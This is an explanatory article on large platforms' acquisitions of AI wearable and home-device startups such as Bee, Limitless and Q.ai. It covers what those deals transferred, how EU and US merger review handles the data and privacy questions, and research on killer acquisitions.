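# Acquisitions of AI Wearable and Home-Device Startups, and How Merger Review Treats Their Data

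## AI devices that record personal life, and how merger control works

Personal-data AI hardware consists of wearable and home devices that continuously sense a person's speech, body, movement or surroundings and use AI to interpret the data. It includes wristbands that transcribe conversation, glasses with cameras, fitness trackers, doorbell cameras and some household robots. Startups developed many of these products, and large platforms (the companies behind the main phone systems, search engines, online shops and social networks) have bought some of those startups. Amazon bought Bee, which makes a recording wristband, and Meta bought Limitless, which makes a recording pendant. Google bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit some years earlier.

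Buying an AI wearable or home-device startup can give the buyer intimate behavioural data, meaning records of conversation, health, sleep, location or home life that reveal private facts. The buyer often already holds other data about the same people. Merger control is a competition authority's power to examine an acquisition, including how the added data affects competition, and to clear it, impose conditions or block it, or ask a court to do so. Legislators wrote merger law to keep markets competitive, not to protect private life, and this causes much of the disagreement about these deals.

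### What the devices sense

The main types of device differ in what they pick up and whether they also record bystanders, people who come within range of someone else's device.

| Device | What it senses | What software can infer | Does it record bystanders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands and pendants that transcribe speech | Nearby sound | Plans, relationships, opinions, health complaints, mood | Yes, anyone within earshot |
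| Smart glasses | Images and sound from the wearer's position | Places, objects, written text, faces, what holds the wearer's attention | Yes, anyone in view or within earshot |
| Fitness trackers | Movement and pulse, often also skin temperature, blood oxygen and location | Sleep, fitness, illness, stress, menstrual cycle, daily routine | Rarely, since most of the sensors read only the wearer's body |
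| Home cameras and video doorbells | Video and sound in or around a home | Who lives there, who visits, when the home is empty | Yes: guests, neighbours, couriers, passers-by |
| Home robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners | Room layout and obstacles, sometimes camera images | Floor plan, size of the home, furnishings, signs of children or pets | Sometimes, if the robot carries a camera or microphone |
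| Muscle and facial-movement sensors | Electrical activity in muscles, or tiny movements of the skin | Intended gestures, handwriting, silently mouthed words, expressions | Usually not |

Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, describes two new Apple Watch features. Live Rewind transcribes the last 15 seconds of sound, and Siri Recap transcribes conversation through the day on a schedule. Apple's assistant Siri then summarises the transcripts. The reporter Joseph Cox wore the watch in a café, and it captured several conversations he was not part of (Cox, 2026, *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*). The summaries covered customers' holiday plans, a group of friends' drunken evening and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details. One café visit cannot show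 how often this happens, but any microphone that runs all day in public places will pick up strangers. Tangermann reports that Apple removes information that identifies the speakers, but a summary that mentions a girlfriend's family and their city may still identify someone to a person who knows them.

Smart glasses add pictures. Meta's glasses have drawn particular public hostility, according to Tangermann, because wearers can film strangers without their noticing.

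A fitness tracker's raw readings look harmless, but software can infer sensitive facts from them. A typical tracker shines light into the skin and measures how much returns. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the reading rises and falls with each heartbeat. Software combines the intervals between beats with arm movements to estimate when the wearer slept and how deeply. Over weeks it also establishes what is normal for that person, and a change such as a faster resting pulse or warmer skin can point to an infection, a pregnancy or a change in drinking habits. A long record therefore reveals more than a short one, and it has value apart from the device that produced it.

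Muscle sensors are newer, and their makers intend them mainly for controlling devices. Electrodes on the wrist pick up the electrical activity of the muscles that move the fingers, and software trained on recordings from many people translates it into clicks, swipes or letters. Sensors that track small facial movements could do the same for words a person mouths silently. It is less clear what else these signals might reveal, such as emotion or disease, than it is for pulse and sleep data.

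The types are also converging. *Privacy concerns intensify as AI turns wearables into personal assistants* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by the analysts GlobalData on a shift from devices that track their owners to devices that assist them. Devices that assist have to record more. For example, a pendant can remind its owner of a promise only if it was recording when the owner made it.

### How an authority reviews a merger

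A review normally begins when the companies notify the authority of the planned deal, and they then wait. They must notify only if the deal exceeds a notification threshold, which legislators set by turnover or by the value of the deal, so a company can buy a startup with few sales without filing anything.

In the EU, the European Commission reviews larger deals, and national authorities may review smaller ones. Companies may not complete one of the larger deals until the Commission approves it. According to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*, the Commission settles more than 90% of cases in a first phase of 25 working days, generally without conditions. If concerns remain, it opens an in-depth second phase of 90 working days, which it can extend by 15 or 20 more. In either phase, the companies may offer commitments, which are binding promises to change the deal or their later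 conduct. At the end of the second phase, the Commission either clears the deal, with or without commitments, or prohibits it. The companies can challenge the decision before the EU courts.

Only 3% of notified deals enter the second phase, and companies withdraw another 2% before it opens (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). As of September 2024, the Commission's second-phase decisions comprised 65 unconditional clearances, 151 clearances with commitments and 33 prohibitions (Koevski, Tusevska and Spasevski, *EU competition law in a nutshell*). Clearances with commitments thus made up about 60% of these decisions, and prohibitions 13%. The totals leave out deals that companies abandoned before a decision, so they understate how often a second-phase review stops a purchase. Even so, the argument over a difficult deal will usually be about which commitments are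 sufficient.

In the United States, companies file with both the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agencies' staff decide which one will investigate. The first waiting period lasts 30 days for most deals. During it, the agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or issue a "Second Request", a demand for internal documents and market data. A Second Request holds up the deal until both companies have substantially complied, and normally for another 30 days after that. The agency may then drop the matter, negotiate a consent agreement (the American counterpart of commitments), or go to court.

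The European Commission can prohibit a merger by its own decision, but an American agency needs a judge's order to keep the companies from closing. The FTC long asked federal courts only for a temporary halt while its in-house tribunal tried the case. It has now begun asking the courts directly for permanent injunctions, according to the law firm Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel’s Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026). An analysis on the legal site Mondaq suggests that this change would in practice hold the FTC and the Justice Department to the same standard, and that cases would take longer to come to trial.

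The European Commission ends its review of a deal with a decision and releases a public version of it. In the United States, a deal can go ahead without a reasoned decision once the waiting period expires, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the agency examined the startup's data and saw no problem or never looked at it.

### The legal tests

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". According to the antitrust handbook *Mergers and Joint Ventures*, the agencies apply this test from the first waiting period onwards. The EU test is whether a deal would significantly impede effective competition, in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. Neither test mentions data or privacy. To apply either one, the authority compares the market it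 expects after the deal with the market it would expect without it.

Merger guidelines explain how an authority forecasts a deal's effect on competition. The American agencies still use the guidelines they issued in 2023, according to Global Legal Post. The European Commission replaced its own in December 2026, and the new ones apply to deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The Commission had published a draft in April, *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026). Lawyers expected only limited changes before adoption, according to Weil's *Scale on up* (2026).

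Under the April draft, the Commission must set out a theory of harm, which explains how the deal would damage competition, and support it with evidence. It bears the burden of proving that the deal would significantly impede the competitive process and so could harm consumers, but it need not measure the harm in every case. The companies must prove any benefits that they claim would outweigh the damage. The Commission may use any kind of evidence, including the companies' internal documents and customers' views, and it does not rank statistics above other evidence. This matters for data because it is hard to put a figure on what five years of sleep records add to an advertising business, but the buyer might have stated in an internal presentation what it wants them for.

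### Horizontal, vertical and conglomerate deals

Competition lawyers sort mergers by the relationship between the two companies. In a horizontal merger, the companies compete with each other, as two makers of fitness trackers do. In a vertical merger, one company supplies or could supply the other, as when an online shop buys the maker of a gadget it sells. A conglomerate merger joins companies that are neither competitors nor supplier and customer, though their products may appeal to the same people.

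Most purchases of device startups by platforms are mainly vertical or conglomerate, because the platform is usually strong in a different market. The link is vertical if the platform controls the phone system that a wristband has to connect to, the shop where customers find it, or the AI model that summarizes its recordings. A platform that sells advertising has a conglomerate link, because advertising has no supply relationship with the wristband but could use what it records. One deal can combine several of these links, and it is also horizontal if the buyer already sells a similar device. Horizontal deals may become more common as platforms build their own recorders. TechRadar's *What is Siri Recaps?* points out that Siri Recap makes the Apple Watch resemble Amazon's Bee, so if Apple bought a recording pendant today, the deal would combine two competing products.

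Authorities are initially more suspicious of horizontal mergers, which immediately remove a competitor, than of vertical or conglomerate ones. In its April draft, the Commission accepts that vertical and conglomerate mergers may have more potential to bring substantial benefits, since the two products can work better together. But it warns that acquisitions by companies with significant market power may still impede competition through foreclosure (denying or degrading rivals' access to something they need) or entrenchment (strengthening an already dominant position).

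The draft gives reasons for both leniency and concern when a platform buys a device startup. The Commission considers startup purchases unlikely to raise competition concerns if they meet certain conditions, and the final guidelines contain what it calls an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals of this kind. But the buyer is often the kind of powerful company that the warning about entrenchment covers. The outcome will depend on whether the Commission gives more weight to the startup's small size or to its new owner's position.

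### Competition harm and privacy harm

A competition harm is damage to rivalry between companies that can leave customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. A privacy harm occurs when someone collects, uses or exposes information about a person in a way that person did not agree to or could not reasonably expect. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a dominant advertising company buys a sleep tracker and, with every user's informed consent, uses its data to target adverts so well that no rival can keep up. Competition may suffer although no user has a privacy complaint. A small company that bought the same tracker and accidentally leaked its records would seriously harm users' privacy, but tracker makers would still compete, and the other makers might gain customers.

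Merger control addresses the first situation but not the second. The European Union's *Non-price effects of mergers* (2018), a note to the OECD, states that the EU regulation aims to control deals "from the point of view of their effect on competition".

The two harms overlap when privacy is part of a product's quality. If makers of recording wristbands compete to keep less audio, customers can choose between them on privacy, as they might on battery life. A merger that ends this competition may let the merged company keep more audio without losing customers, and an authority can treat that change much like a price rise. For this argument to work, privacy must influence what customers choose, and the merger must cause the decline in privacy. The merger is not the cause if a struggling startup was about to loosen its privacy terms anyway.

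Some evidence supports the first condition. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) says that privacy fears could slow the adoption of AI devices, which suggests that customers care about privacy. But a theory of harm needs evidence that customers choose between devices based on privacy, and a refusal to buy any recording device doesn't show that.

The Commission's older guidelines treated data protection, privacy and other non-price factors briefly or not at all, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Evolving Role of Non-Price Competitive Parameters in EU Merger Review* notes. In the April draft, the Commission lists privacy both as something companies may compete on and as something a merger may worsen. It also concedes that many non-price factors are hard to quantify.

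Collecting less data can make a product worse. To protect privacy, Apple does not train Siri Recap on the wearer's voice. As a result, Tangermann reports, Siri has trouble detecting when the wearer is in a conversation, and one reviewer's watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were events in her life. A buyer that collected more voice data might offer a more accurate device with weaker privacy, and a merger authority would have to decide whether customers were better or worse off overall.

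This reasoning does not easily cover bystanders. In the draft, the Commission uses "consumers" to mean business customers and final consumers, and extends the protection to other trading partners. A stranger recorded at the next café table is none of these, and cannot switch to a more discreet device because the wearer chooses it. Strong competition between device makers might not help bystanders, since some wearers will prefer the product that records everyone in the room.

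## What buyers obtained in the recent deals

A platform that buys a device startup can obtain five different things, and few purchases transfer all of them.

- **The stored database** is what the startup has already collected and kept, such as two years of transcripts or sleep records.
- **The continuing stream** is the new data that arrives each day while people go on wearing the device. It ends if the buyer shuts the product down.
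- **The technology** consists of the sensors, software, trained models and patents with which the buyer can build a stream of its own, in the same device or another.
- **The staff** know how to make the technology work and can design the next version.
- **The users' consent** comes with their accounts. A customer has already accepted terms and often linked an email account and calendar. The buyer can then ask that customer to accept new terms or connect the account to its other services, which is easier than winning a new customer.

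An authority can measure a database that exists at the time of the deal, but it has to forecast the data that a new technology might later produce. A promise to keep the startup's records separate from the buyer's other data would also achieve little if the startup had no customers.

| Deal | Price | Device or technology | Stored data | Continuing stream | Technology | Staff | Consent and accounts |
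|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP–Humane (February 2025) | $116 million | AI Pin, a clip-on assistant with a camera | No | No | Yes | Many | No |
| OpenAI–io (May 2025) | $6.5 billion | None on sale | No | No | Yes, at the design stage | Yes | No |
| Amazon–Bee (July 2025) | Undisclosed | Wristband that transcribes speech | Yes, but no audio | Yes | Yes | Amazon offered everyone a job | Yes |
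| Meta–Limitless (December 2025) | Undisclosed | Pendant that records speech | Yes, except in the countries Limitless left | Yes, from existing owners only | Yes | Yes | Yes, from users who accepted new terms |
| Apple–Q.ai (January 2026) | Reportedly close to $2 billion | Sensing of facial movements | No customer records | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple–Sonera (September 2026) | Not known | Sensors for brain and muscle signals | No known customer records | No | Yes | Not known | No |

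A "yes" under stored data means the records came with the business. The buyer may still be unable to read them, as Amazon says is the case with Bee's transcripts.

### Amazon and Bee

Bee, a startup in San Francisco, sold its wristband for $49.99 plus $19 a month, according to The Independent. The band's microphones picked up conversation, and an app turned it into summaries of the day, reminders and suggestions. Unless the owner muted it with a button, the band could pick up everything they said, according to Engadget's *Amazon is acquiring an AI wearable that listens to everything you do*. Bee advertised the band for tracking one's successes and failings as a parent, among other uses, so the company expected people to wear it at home with their children.

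Before the sale, Bee's policy was not to save audio or use it to train AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Bee did save what it learned about each user, including summaries of conversations and messages, but users could delete all of it. Bee had also discussed recording only people who had consented and moving the AI processing from remote servers to the device. Both changes would have reduced what any buyer received. eWeek questioned whether such plans would go ahead under Amazon.

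Amazon kept the terms of the purchase confidential and offered jobs to all of Bee's employees. It had closed its own health tracker, Halo, in 2023, so the deal brought it back into wearables that monitor the body or daily life. Amazon said at the time that it cared about privacy, but it did not commit to Bee's rule against storing audio, according to Security Boulevard's *Amazon AI Privacy Panic* (2025). For several months, Bee's customers could not be sure that Amazon would keep the promise they had relied on.

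The promise survived the acquisition. In a 2026 post, Amazon published a statement from Bee that it processes conversations as they happen and never stores audio. Bee added that, since joining Amazon, it had prevented anyone but the customer, including Bee and Amazon, from reading the customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer chose to share them.

Bee's wristband started by summarising conversations, and it also began doing more with the data under its new owner. A feature called Actions connects Bee to the user's email and calendar, so that it can draft a message the user has just promised to send. Daily Insights looks for trends over weeks in the user's feelings and relationships. Bee can also draw on HealthKit, Apple's system for sharing health readings between apps. GeekWire reported that Amazon would not say at that stage whether it planned to integrate Bee with its voice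 assistant, Alexa.

*Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* (Dotson, 2026) describes the two Bee devices that Amazon introduced in October 2026. The Bee Frontier is a $75 wristband. The Bee Eclipse costs $100, is shaped like a credit card and attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. The subscription is about $12 a month. Bee says that people who bought the earlier wristband before 15 October keep its existing features for free but need the paid plan for new ones. Amazon kept Bee as a product line and connected it to the rest of the company, although *Two Bees or not two Bees, that is the question* (Henderson, 2026) recalls that some observers had expected it to use the startup purely to improve Alexa.

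Customers can now link Bee to Alexa+, the current version of the assistant, and to Amazon.com. They can ask Alexa for a meeting summary or a half-forgotten detail without taking out a phone. The Amazon.com link lets Amazon use what people say to recommend products. If someone remarks at dinner that her running shoes have worn out, Bee transcribes the remark and picks out the product, and running shoes can then appear among the recommendations in the Bee app and on her Amazon home page. Amazon could have learned the same thing from a search for running shoes, but only once she had decided to shop.

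Amazon says that Bee deletes all the audio it processes and protects transcripts with encryption that the customer's device controls. These are substantial protections. Nobody can leak or replay a deleted recording, which matters because Amazon had to answer concerns a few years ago that employees were reviewing Alexa recordings, some of them made by accident. But the transcripts remain, and they are enough for a shopping recommendation. The encryption prevents Amazon from reading them only until the customer decides to share. A customer who links Bee to Amazon.com is choosing to share something, and the two assurances do not settle whether the store receives just the name of a product or more of the conversation around it.

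The customer's consent may be the most valuable part of Amazon's deal for Bee. Bee's old summaries were of limited use to Amazon if it could not read them, but an existing customer who links two accounts agrees to give Amazon information from then on.

The people around the customer give no such permission. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, reports an objection from Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, that the new devices' consent prompt and indicator light reach the wearer and not the people being recorded. Amazon replied by pointing to an automatic shutoff and to reminders that users should ask permission. On either account, bystanders depend on the wearer's courtesy. Some American states also require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording, and Oreskovic (2025), in *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*,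 asked how Bee would fit with those laws.

### Meta and Limitless

Limitless started with Rewind, an app released in 2022 that recorded the text and sound passing through a user's computer and made all of it searchable, according to 9to5Mac's *Rewind Mac app shutting down following Meta’s acquisition of Limitless* (2025). The company then applied the idea beyond the computer with the Pendant, a small microphone that clips to clothing or hangs round the neck.

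Meta bought Limitless on 5 December 2025, and Limitless stopped selling the Pendant the same day. Siroker (2025) told existing customers in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* that they would have support throughout 2026 and no longer pay a subscription. To continue, customers had to accept a new privacy policy and terms of service. They could also export or delete their data. Rewind stopped capturing on 19 December, and the desktop and web apps stopped making new recordings, though users could still open old ones.

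Limitless' archive, unlike Bee's, included audio. Full recordings stay in the customer's account until the customer deletes them or closes the account, according to Limitless' *Privacy*, and customers can choose to keep audio for a day, a week, a month, a year or forever. Audio holds more information than a transcript of the same conversation and does more damage if it leaks. A company can run it through a better speech model years later, tell the speakers apart by their voices, or study tone and background noise.

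Limitless' *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day of the purchase, covers all audio that the Pendant captures, along with information from Gmail and Google Calendar if the customer connects them. It allows Limitless to disclose information to affiliates for "improvement, and development of products and services across our corporate group", which now includes Meta. The same clause might have mattered little at a small company, but here it allows one of the world's largest advertising companies to use recordings of private conversations to develop its products, though it does not prove that Meta has done so.

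If the company is sold, the policy also keeps each piece of information under the terms in force when Limitless collected it. If the previous version had the same rule, Meta's rights over older recordings would depend on the older terms, and the new terms would matter mainly for recordings made from December 2025 onwards. That would explain why Limitless asked people to agree again after it stopped selling the device. Customers had a real choice, since they could take their data and leave, but those who stayed got the full service free.

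According to the company's help page for bystanders, they have little control over what the Pendant records. It may capture a nearby person's voice, a transcript and a summary, and the app may help the owner recognise the same speaker across recordings. Liou, in *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, states that Limitless may use this information to train AI models, including those of its affiliates. The recordings belong to the person who made them. The company advises worried bystanders to contact that person first, which they can do only if they know who it was.

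Limitless withdrew its service from Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom on the day of the announcement. Customers there had until 19 December 2025 to download their data. Limitless said it would then permanently delete their accounts and all associated data. It gave no reason in the announcement. Several of these places, including the EU, the UK and Brazil, have comprehensive data-protection laws, which may have made it harder to transfer the accounts to Meta, but this is speculation.

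Meta therefore took over neither the customer records nor the stream in those countries. On the day Limitless announced the sale, European customers lost the service they had bought the Pendant for. Meta did not keep their recordings long term. If an authority could have examined the deal and had looked only for a growing store of European data, it would have found a shrinking one. Deleting a recording does not remove what an AI model has already learned from it.

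Elsewhere, the stream of pendant data can only shrink, because pendants break or go out of use and Limitless sells no replacements. It was probably small compared with what Meta already had. The Decoder's *Meta's leaked memo reveals AI pendant, supersensing glasses, and enterprise wearables strategy* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million Meta-powered smart glasses in 2025. Meta also plans glasses that keep their cameras and sensors running for hours to help the wearer keep track of the day.

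Limitless's technology and staff are therefore the likelier reason for the purchase. Meta moved the startup's engineers and technology into Reality Labs, its hardware division, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Acquires AI-Wearables Start-Up Limitless as it Doubles Down on 'Personal Superintelligence'*. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta is developing an AI pendant* reports that Meta is now developing its own pendant based on Limitless's assets and technology. The Decoder reports that internal testing is to start in spring 2027. Meta has also shown the Muse Charm, a handheld puck with an animated character for talking to its AI (MacRumors' *Meta Did a 'One More Thing' and It's an AI Tamagotchi* (2026)). If the pendant reaches the market, the purchase will have helped create a much larger stream of data than the one Meta bought, under terms Meta wrote from the start.

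### Apple's purchases of sensing technology

In 2026, Apple bought two companies that were valuable for their sensing technology rather than for any customers. The first was Q.ai, an Israeli startup that develops technology to read facial movements and understand silent communication. Apple did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of close to $2 billion, which would make the deal Apple's second-largest purchase, after the headphone maker Beats in 2014.

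Q.ai had worked in secret since 2022, according to The Next Web's *Apple buys “Silent Speech” AI startup for $2B*. Its software detects faint sounds and facial movements too small to notice, and uses them to work out what a person means to say. Its patents suggest uses in headphones and glasses, which would let someone in a library give a command without speaking aloud. The company must have needed recordings of faces to develop this, but research recordings differ from data about paying customers' daily lives.

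One of Q.ai's founders, Aviad Maizels, also helped create a startup that Apple bought more than a decade ago and used to develop Face ID, the system that unlocks an iPhone by scanning its owner's face. That purchase didn't bring Apple a large collection of face scans either. Apple put the technology into its own phones, and the scans came from people who bought them. Apple designed Face ID to keep the scans on the phone, which shows that a buyer can distribute a sensor widely without collecting its data centrally. Whether Apple will do the same with facial movements that reveal unspoken words depends on design decisions it makes long after the deal closes.

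The second purchase, in September, was Sonera, a Californian company that makes sensors for measuring neural signals from outside the body. The possible uses range from monitoring muscles to controlling devices by thought, according to AppleInsider's *Apple acquires brain imaging firm for health and accessibility features* (2026). Some of these would benefit people who cannot use their hands or voice. But brain and muscle signals are among the most intimate kinds of data, and Apple already has the watches, earphones and accounts to gather them on a large scale. An authority would learn almost nothing about the deal's importance from the number of customer records Sonera held.

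Apple also gained the ability to transcribe daily conversation, but it did so by building the feature into its own watch rather than buying a recording startup. MacRumors reports that Apple has shelved a plan for an AI pendant. Merger control covers only the data a company gets through acquisitions, so no merger rules could have stopped Apple from adding this data.

### io and Humane

OpenAI paid $6.5 billion for io Products, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. The startup had no device on the market, so it had no customer records to transfer. OpenAI obtained designers, engineers and work in progress. OpenAI reportedly has more than 200 people developing a family of devices, including a smart speaker and possibly a phone, according to The Decoder. The deal resembles an acquihire, a purchase made mainly to obtain a startup's staff, though the price was unusually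 high.

HP's purchase from Humane was closer to salvage. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 camera-equipped assistant that clipped to clothing, had failed. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software platform, patents and many of its technical staff, but not the Pin business. Humane shut down the Pins' online services ten days after the announcement and told owners it would delete their data. HP did not take the customer records because they had little value to it.

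The buyers of io and Q.ai, the startups with the largest known prices in this group, obtained no customer database. This is weak evidence that platforms currently pay more for the means to build new devices than for startups' accumulated records. Amazon and Meta, the two buyers that did take over customer accounts, have not disclosed what they paid, and most of these startups were young and had few users. Records could matter more to the price of a tracker maker with millions of customers and ten years of their sleep data.

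### Plaud and the independent alternative

Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless* describes Meta's decision to wind down the Pendant as a sign of "the death of the category". If independent makers of recording devices cannot survive, a platform does little harm to competition by buying one, because the startup would have disappeared anyway. Humane's failure supports this view, as do the results at Friend, which made an AI companion pendant. Friend had $348,000 in sales by September 2025 and turned to a web-based chatbot the following month.

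Plaud is the main evidence on the other side. It makes small recorders, from $159, that attach to a phone or pin to clothing, and an app transcribes and summarises what they record. *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company has more than two million users and projects sales of $500 million for 2026. The United States, Japan and Europe account for nearly 80% of its business. Plaud sells mainly to professionals who want meeting notes, and gives every user 300 free minutes of transcription a month. It is also developing a wearable that would send what it picks up to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user.

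The sales figure is the company's own June forecast, and one success does not show that Bee or Limitless would have done as well. They sold to people who wanted a record of their whole day, which may be harder to sell than meeting notes. Still, Plaud is a reason to doubt that a recording startup must either sell itself to a platform or close. If a buyer made this argument, an authority would need evidence about the particular startup, such as its cash, its sales and any other offers.

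Plaud is independent, but its recorders depend on a phone app, and it relies on language models from other firms, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI is designing its own devices, and Google has announced smart glasses with Samsung and Qualcomm, so both suppliers are preparing to sell AI hardware to the same public as Plaud.

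## Do large firms buy startups to shut them down?

Limitless stopped selling its Pendant the day Meta bought the company, but Bee launched two new devices after Amazon bought it. When a product disappears after a purchase, critics often suspect a killer acquisition, in which a company buys a startup to end a product that could have competed with its own. Researchers have found good evidence of killer acquisitions among drug companies. The evidence on large technology companies is harder to interpret because they end most of the products they buy and could have several reasons for doing so.

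### Why an owner might drop a good product

Suppose an established company, the incumbent, makes a profit of 100 from its fitness tracker. A startup has a half-finished device that would earn 40 but needs another 20 of spending before it can go on sale. The device would also reduce the incumbent's profit by 30, because some customers would switch to it.

An independent startup finishes the device because it gains 40 − 20 = 20 and has no older product to protect. An incumbent that owns the device would also lose 30 on its older product. Finishing the device would then bring it 40 − 30 − 20 = −10, so it does better to shelve it.

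The incumbent would pay up to 30 to keep the device off the market, and the startup would accept anything above 20. At a price of 25, each firm is 5 better off than if the startup had stayed independent. Customers are worse off because they never get the new device, and the incumbent has less reason to cut its prices or improve its tracker.

The outcome is sensitive to the numbers. After the first row, each row of this table changes one number in the example.

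| Situation | Startup's gain from finishing | Incumbent's gain from finishing, as owner | What the incumbent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 − 30 − 20 = −10 | Shelves the device |
| Only 5 left to spend | 40 − 5 = 35 | 40 − 30 − 5 = 5 | Finishes it |
| Device takes only 10 from the incumbent | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 − 10 − 20 = 10 | Finishes it |
| Device adds 10 to the incumbent's profit | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 + 10 − 20 = 30 | Finishes it |

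In the last row, the device is a complement, perhaps because people who wear it buy more from the incumbent's online shop. This gives the incumbent a stronger reason to finish the device than the startup had. But if the shop would gain that 10 no matter who owned the device, the incumbent has no reason to pay more than the 20 the startup is worth by itself. It will pay more only if owning the device adds something, such as a closer link between the device and the shop.

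The second row matters for devices already on sale. Their makers have spent most of the development money, so a buyer saves less by dropping the devices, though keeping them on sale still means paying for manufacturing, servers and support.

### Evidence from drug companies

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) sets out this incentive in a general model and tests it on the pharmaceutical industry. One of its examples is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it. The FTC later argued that Questcor had prevented a challenge to its monopoly.

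Drug companies make good subjects for this research because their projects pass through recorded stages, so an outsider can see whether work continued under a new owner. Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class with the same mechanism.

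Drug projects that overlapped with one of the buyer's own drugs were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase than projects that did not. Before the purchase, the two groups had progressed at similar rates. The gap appeared mainly where few other drugs competed and where the patent on the buyer's own drug had years left. The model predicts this pattern because the buyer has the most profit to protect in those cases.

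These records do not show buyers' motives, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated the number of killings indirectly. After statistical adjustment, overlapping projects continued at a rate of 13.4% and other purchased projects at 17.5%. The researchers assumed that some overlapping projects were bought to be killed and never continued, while the rest continued at the 17.5% rate. Under that assumption, killings must make up 23.4% of overlapping purchases to produce the 13.4% rate. Since 22.7% of all purchased projects overlapped, killings come to 5.3% of all purchases. Using projects that nobody bought as the benchmark raises the estimate to 7.4%. The two estimates imply 46 to 63 killings a year.

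The researchers also found that deals bunched just below the American notification threshold, but only when the buyer had an overlapping drug. Of the projects in deals up to 5% below the threshold, 1.8% eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1% in deals up to 5% above it. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test at an invented threshold, so the slightly lower price alone does not explain it. Some buyers seem to have kept deals small enough to avoid review.

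Cunningham and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for why drug buyers ended projects. Only 22% of inventors moved to the new owner, which suggests that the buyers did not mainly want the staff. The buyers' later drugs did not resemble the ones they had dropped, which suggests that they did not reuse the technology either. Acquiring staff or reusing technology is a more plausible motive in software and devices, where a team can apply what it knows to a different product. Cunningham and colleagues caution that weaker patent protection, the importance of skilled staff and scarce data make the technology sector harder to study.

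### What platforms do with the products they buy

*Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) traced 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought from 2015 to 2017. It counted a product as discontinued if the company announced its end, took down its website, stopped offering it there, or stopped supporting or updating it. The five firms discontinued 60% of the products, most of them within a year. Another 27% were still running, and the status of the rest was unclear. Apple discontinued 79% and Microsoft 50%.

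Some of these products survived in another form. Under this test, a product is discontinued if it is no longer available under its original brand, so a feature that Apple rebuilt into the iPhone under a new name would count. Others may have failed, or the buyer may have wanted only the technology or the staff.

Platforms were more likely to discontinue acquired products in their core line of business. This could mean they bought the startups to shut them down, since a company has the most profit to protect in its core business, but a company can also use new technology most easily there. Gautier and Lamesch conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, though they still want authorities to intervene more in such deals. According to Digital Regulation Platform's *M&A activity of the main digital platform providers*, they had previously applied set criteria to the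 same 175 purchases and found one startup that was possibly bought to be shut down, the photo-filter company Masquerade, which Facebook bought in 2016.

Gautier and Maitry (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation*, extended the period to 2021 and sorted 329 purchases into finer categories. They called a company "continued" if it kept its brand and website (28%), "integrated" if its products survived on the buyer's own site (6%), "not active" if its products had vanished without an announcement (45.5%), and "killed" if someone had announced their end (12%). They could not classify the rest. They warn that the "killed" label describes only what happened to the product and does not show why the buyer made the purchase. Belonging to the buyer's main product group was the only factor that clearly raised a product's chance of an announced ending.

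A later update, *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025), looked for signs of motive by counting announced endings that came soon after the purchase and where the buyer had a similar product of its own. Of 36 announced endings with enough information, 15 came in the same calendar year as the purchase, and in six of these the buyer had an alternative. Another six came a year later, three of them with an alternative. There were therefore nine suspicious cases among more than 300 purchases, and even these could have innocent explanations.

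The low count depends on excluding products that disappeared without an announcement, which outnumber the announced endings by more than three to one. A company that bought a competitor to shut it down would not have to announce the closure. The two-year window also misses slower cases. Apple closed Fleetsmith, which managed businesses' Apple devices, two years after buying it, and referred customers to alternatives, including a comparable Apple service. Bottan works for the economic consultancy RBB Economics, which has advised Google on a merger, though the article gives the two writers' own opinions.

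Other counts also show that products often end after an acquisition, but they don't explain why. SOMO's *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days* found that the websites of 67% of 191 acquired companies were no longer available. SOMO, a campaigning research group, cautions that this does not mean the buyers shut them all down. Gautier and Maitry cite a study of software startups by Luise Eisfeld, in which 57% of acquired products were discontinued under their original brand, rising to 80% when the buyer was one of the five platforms.

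Buyers tend to collect more personal data through the products they keep. In research that Gautier and Maitry summarise, Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler used Google Play Store records to follow Android apps that the five platforms had bought. About half of the apps were discontinued. The rest increasingly became free but collected more data from their users.

### Effects on rivals and on innovation

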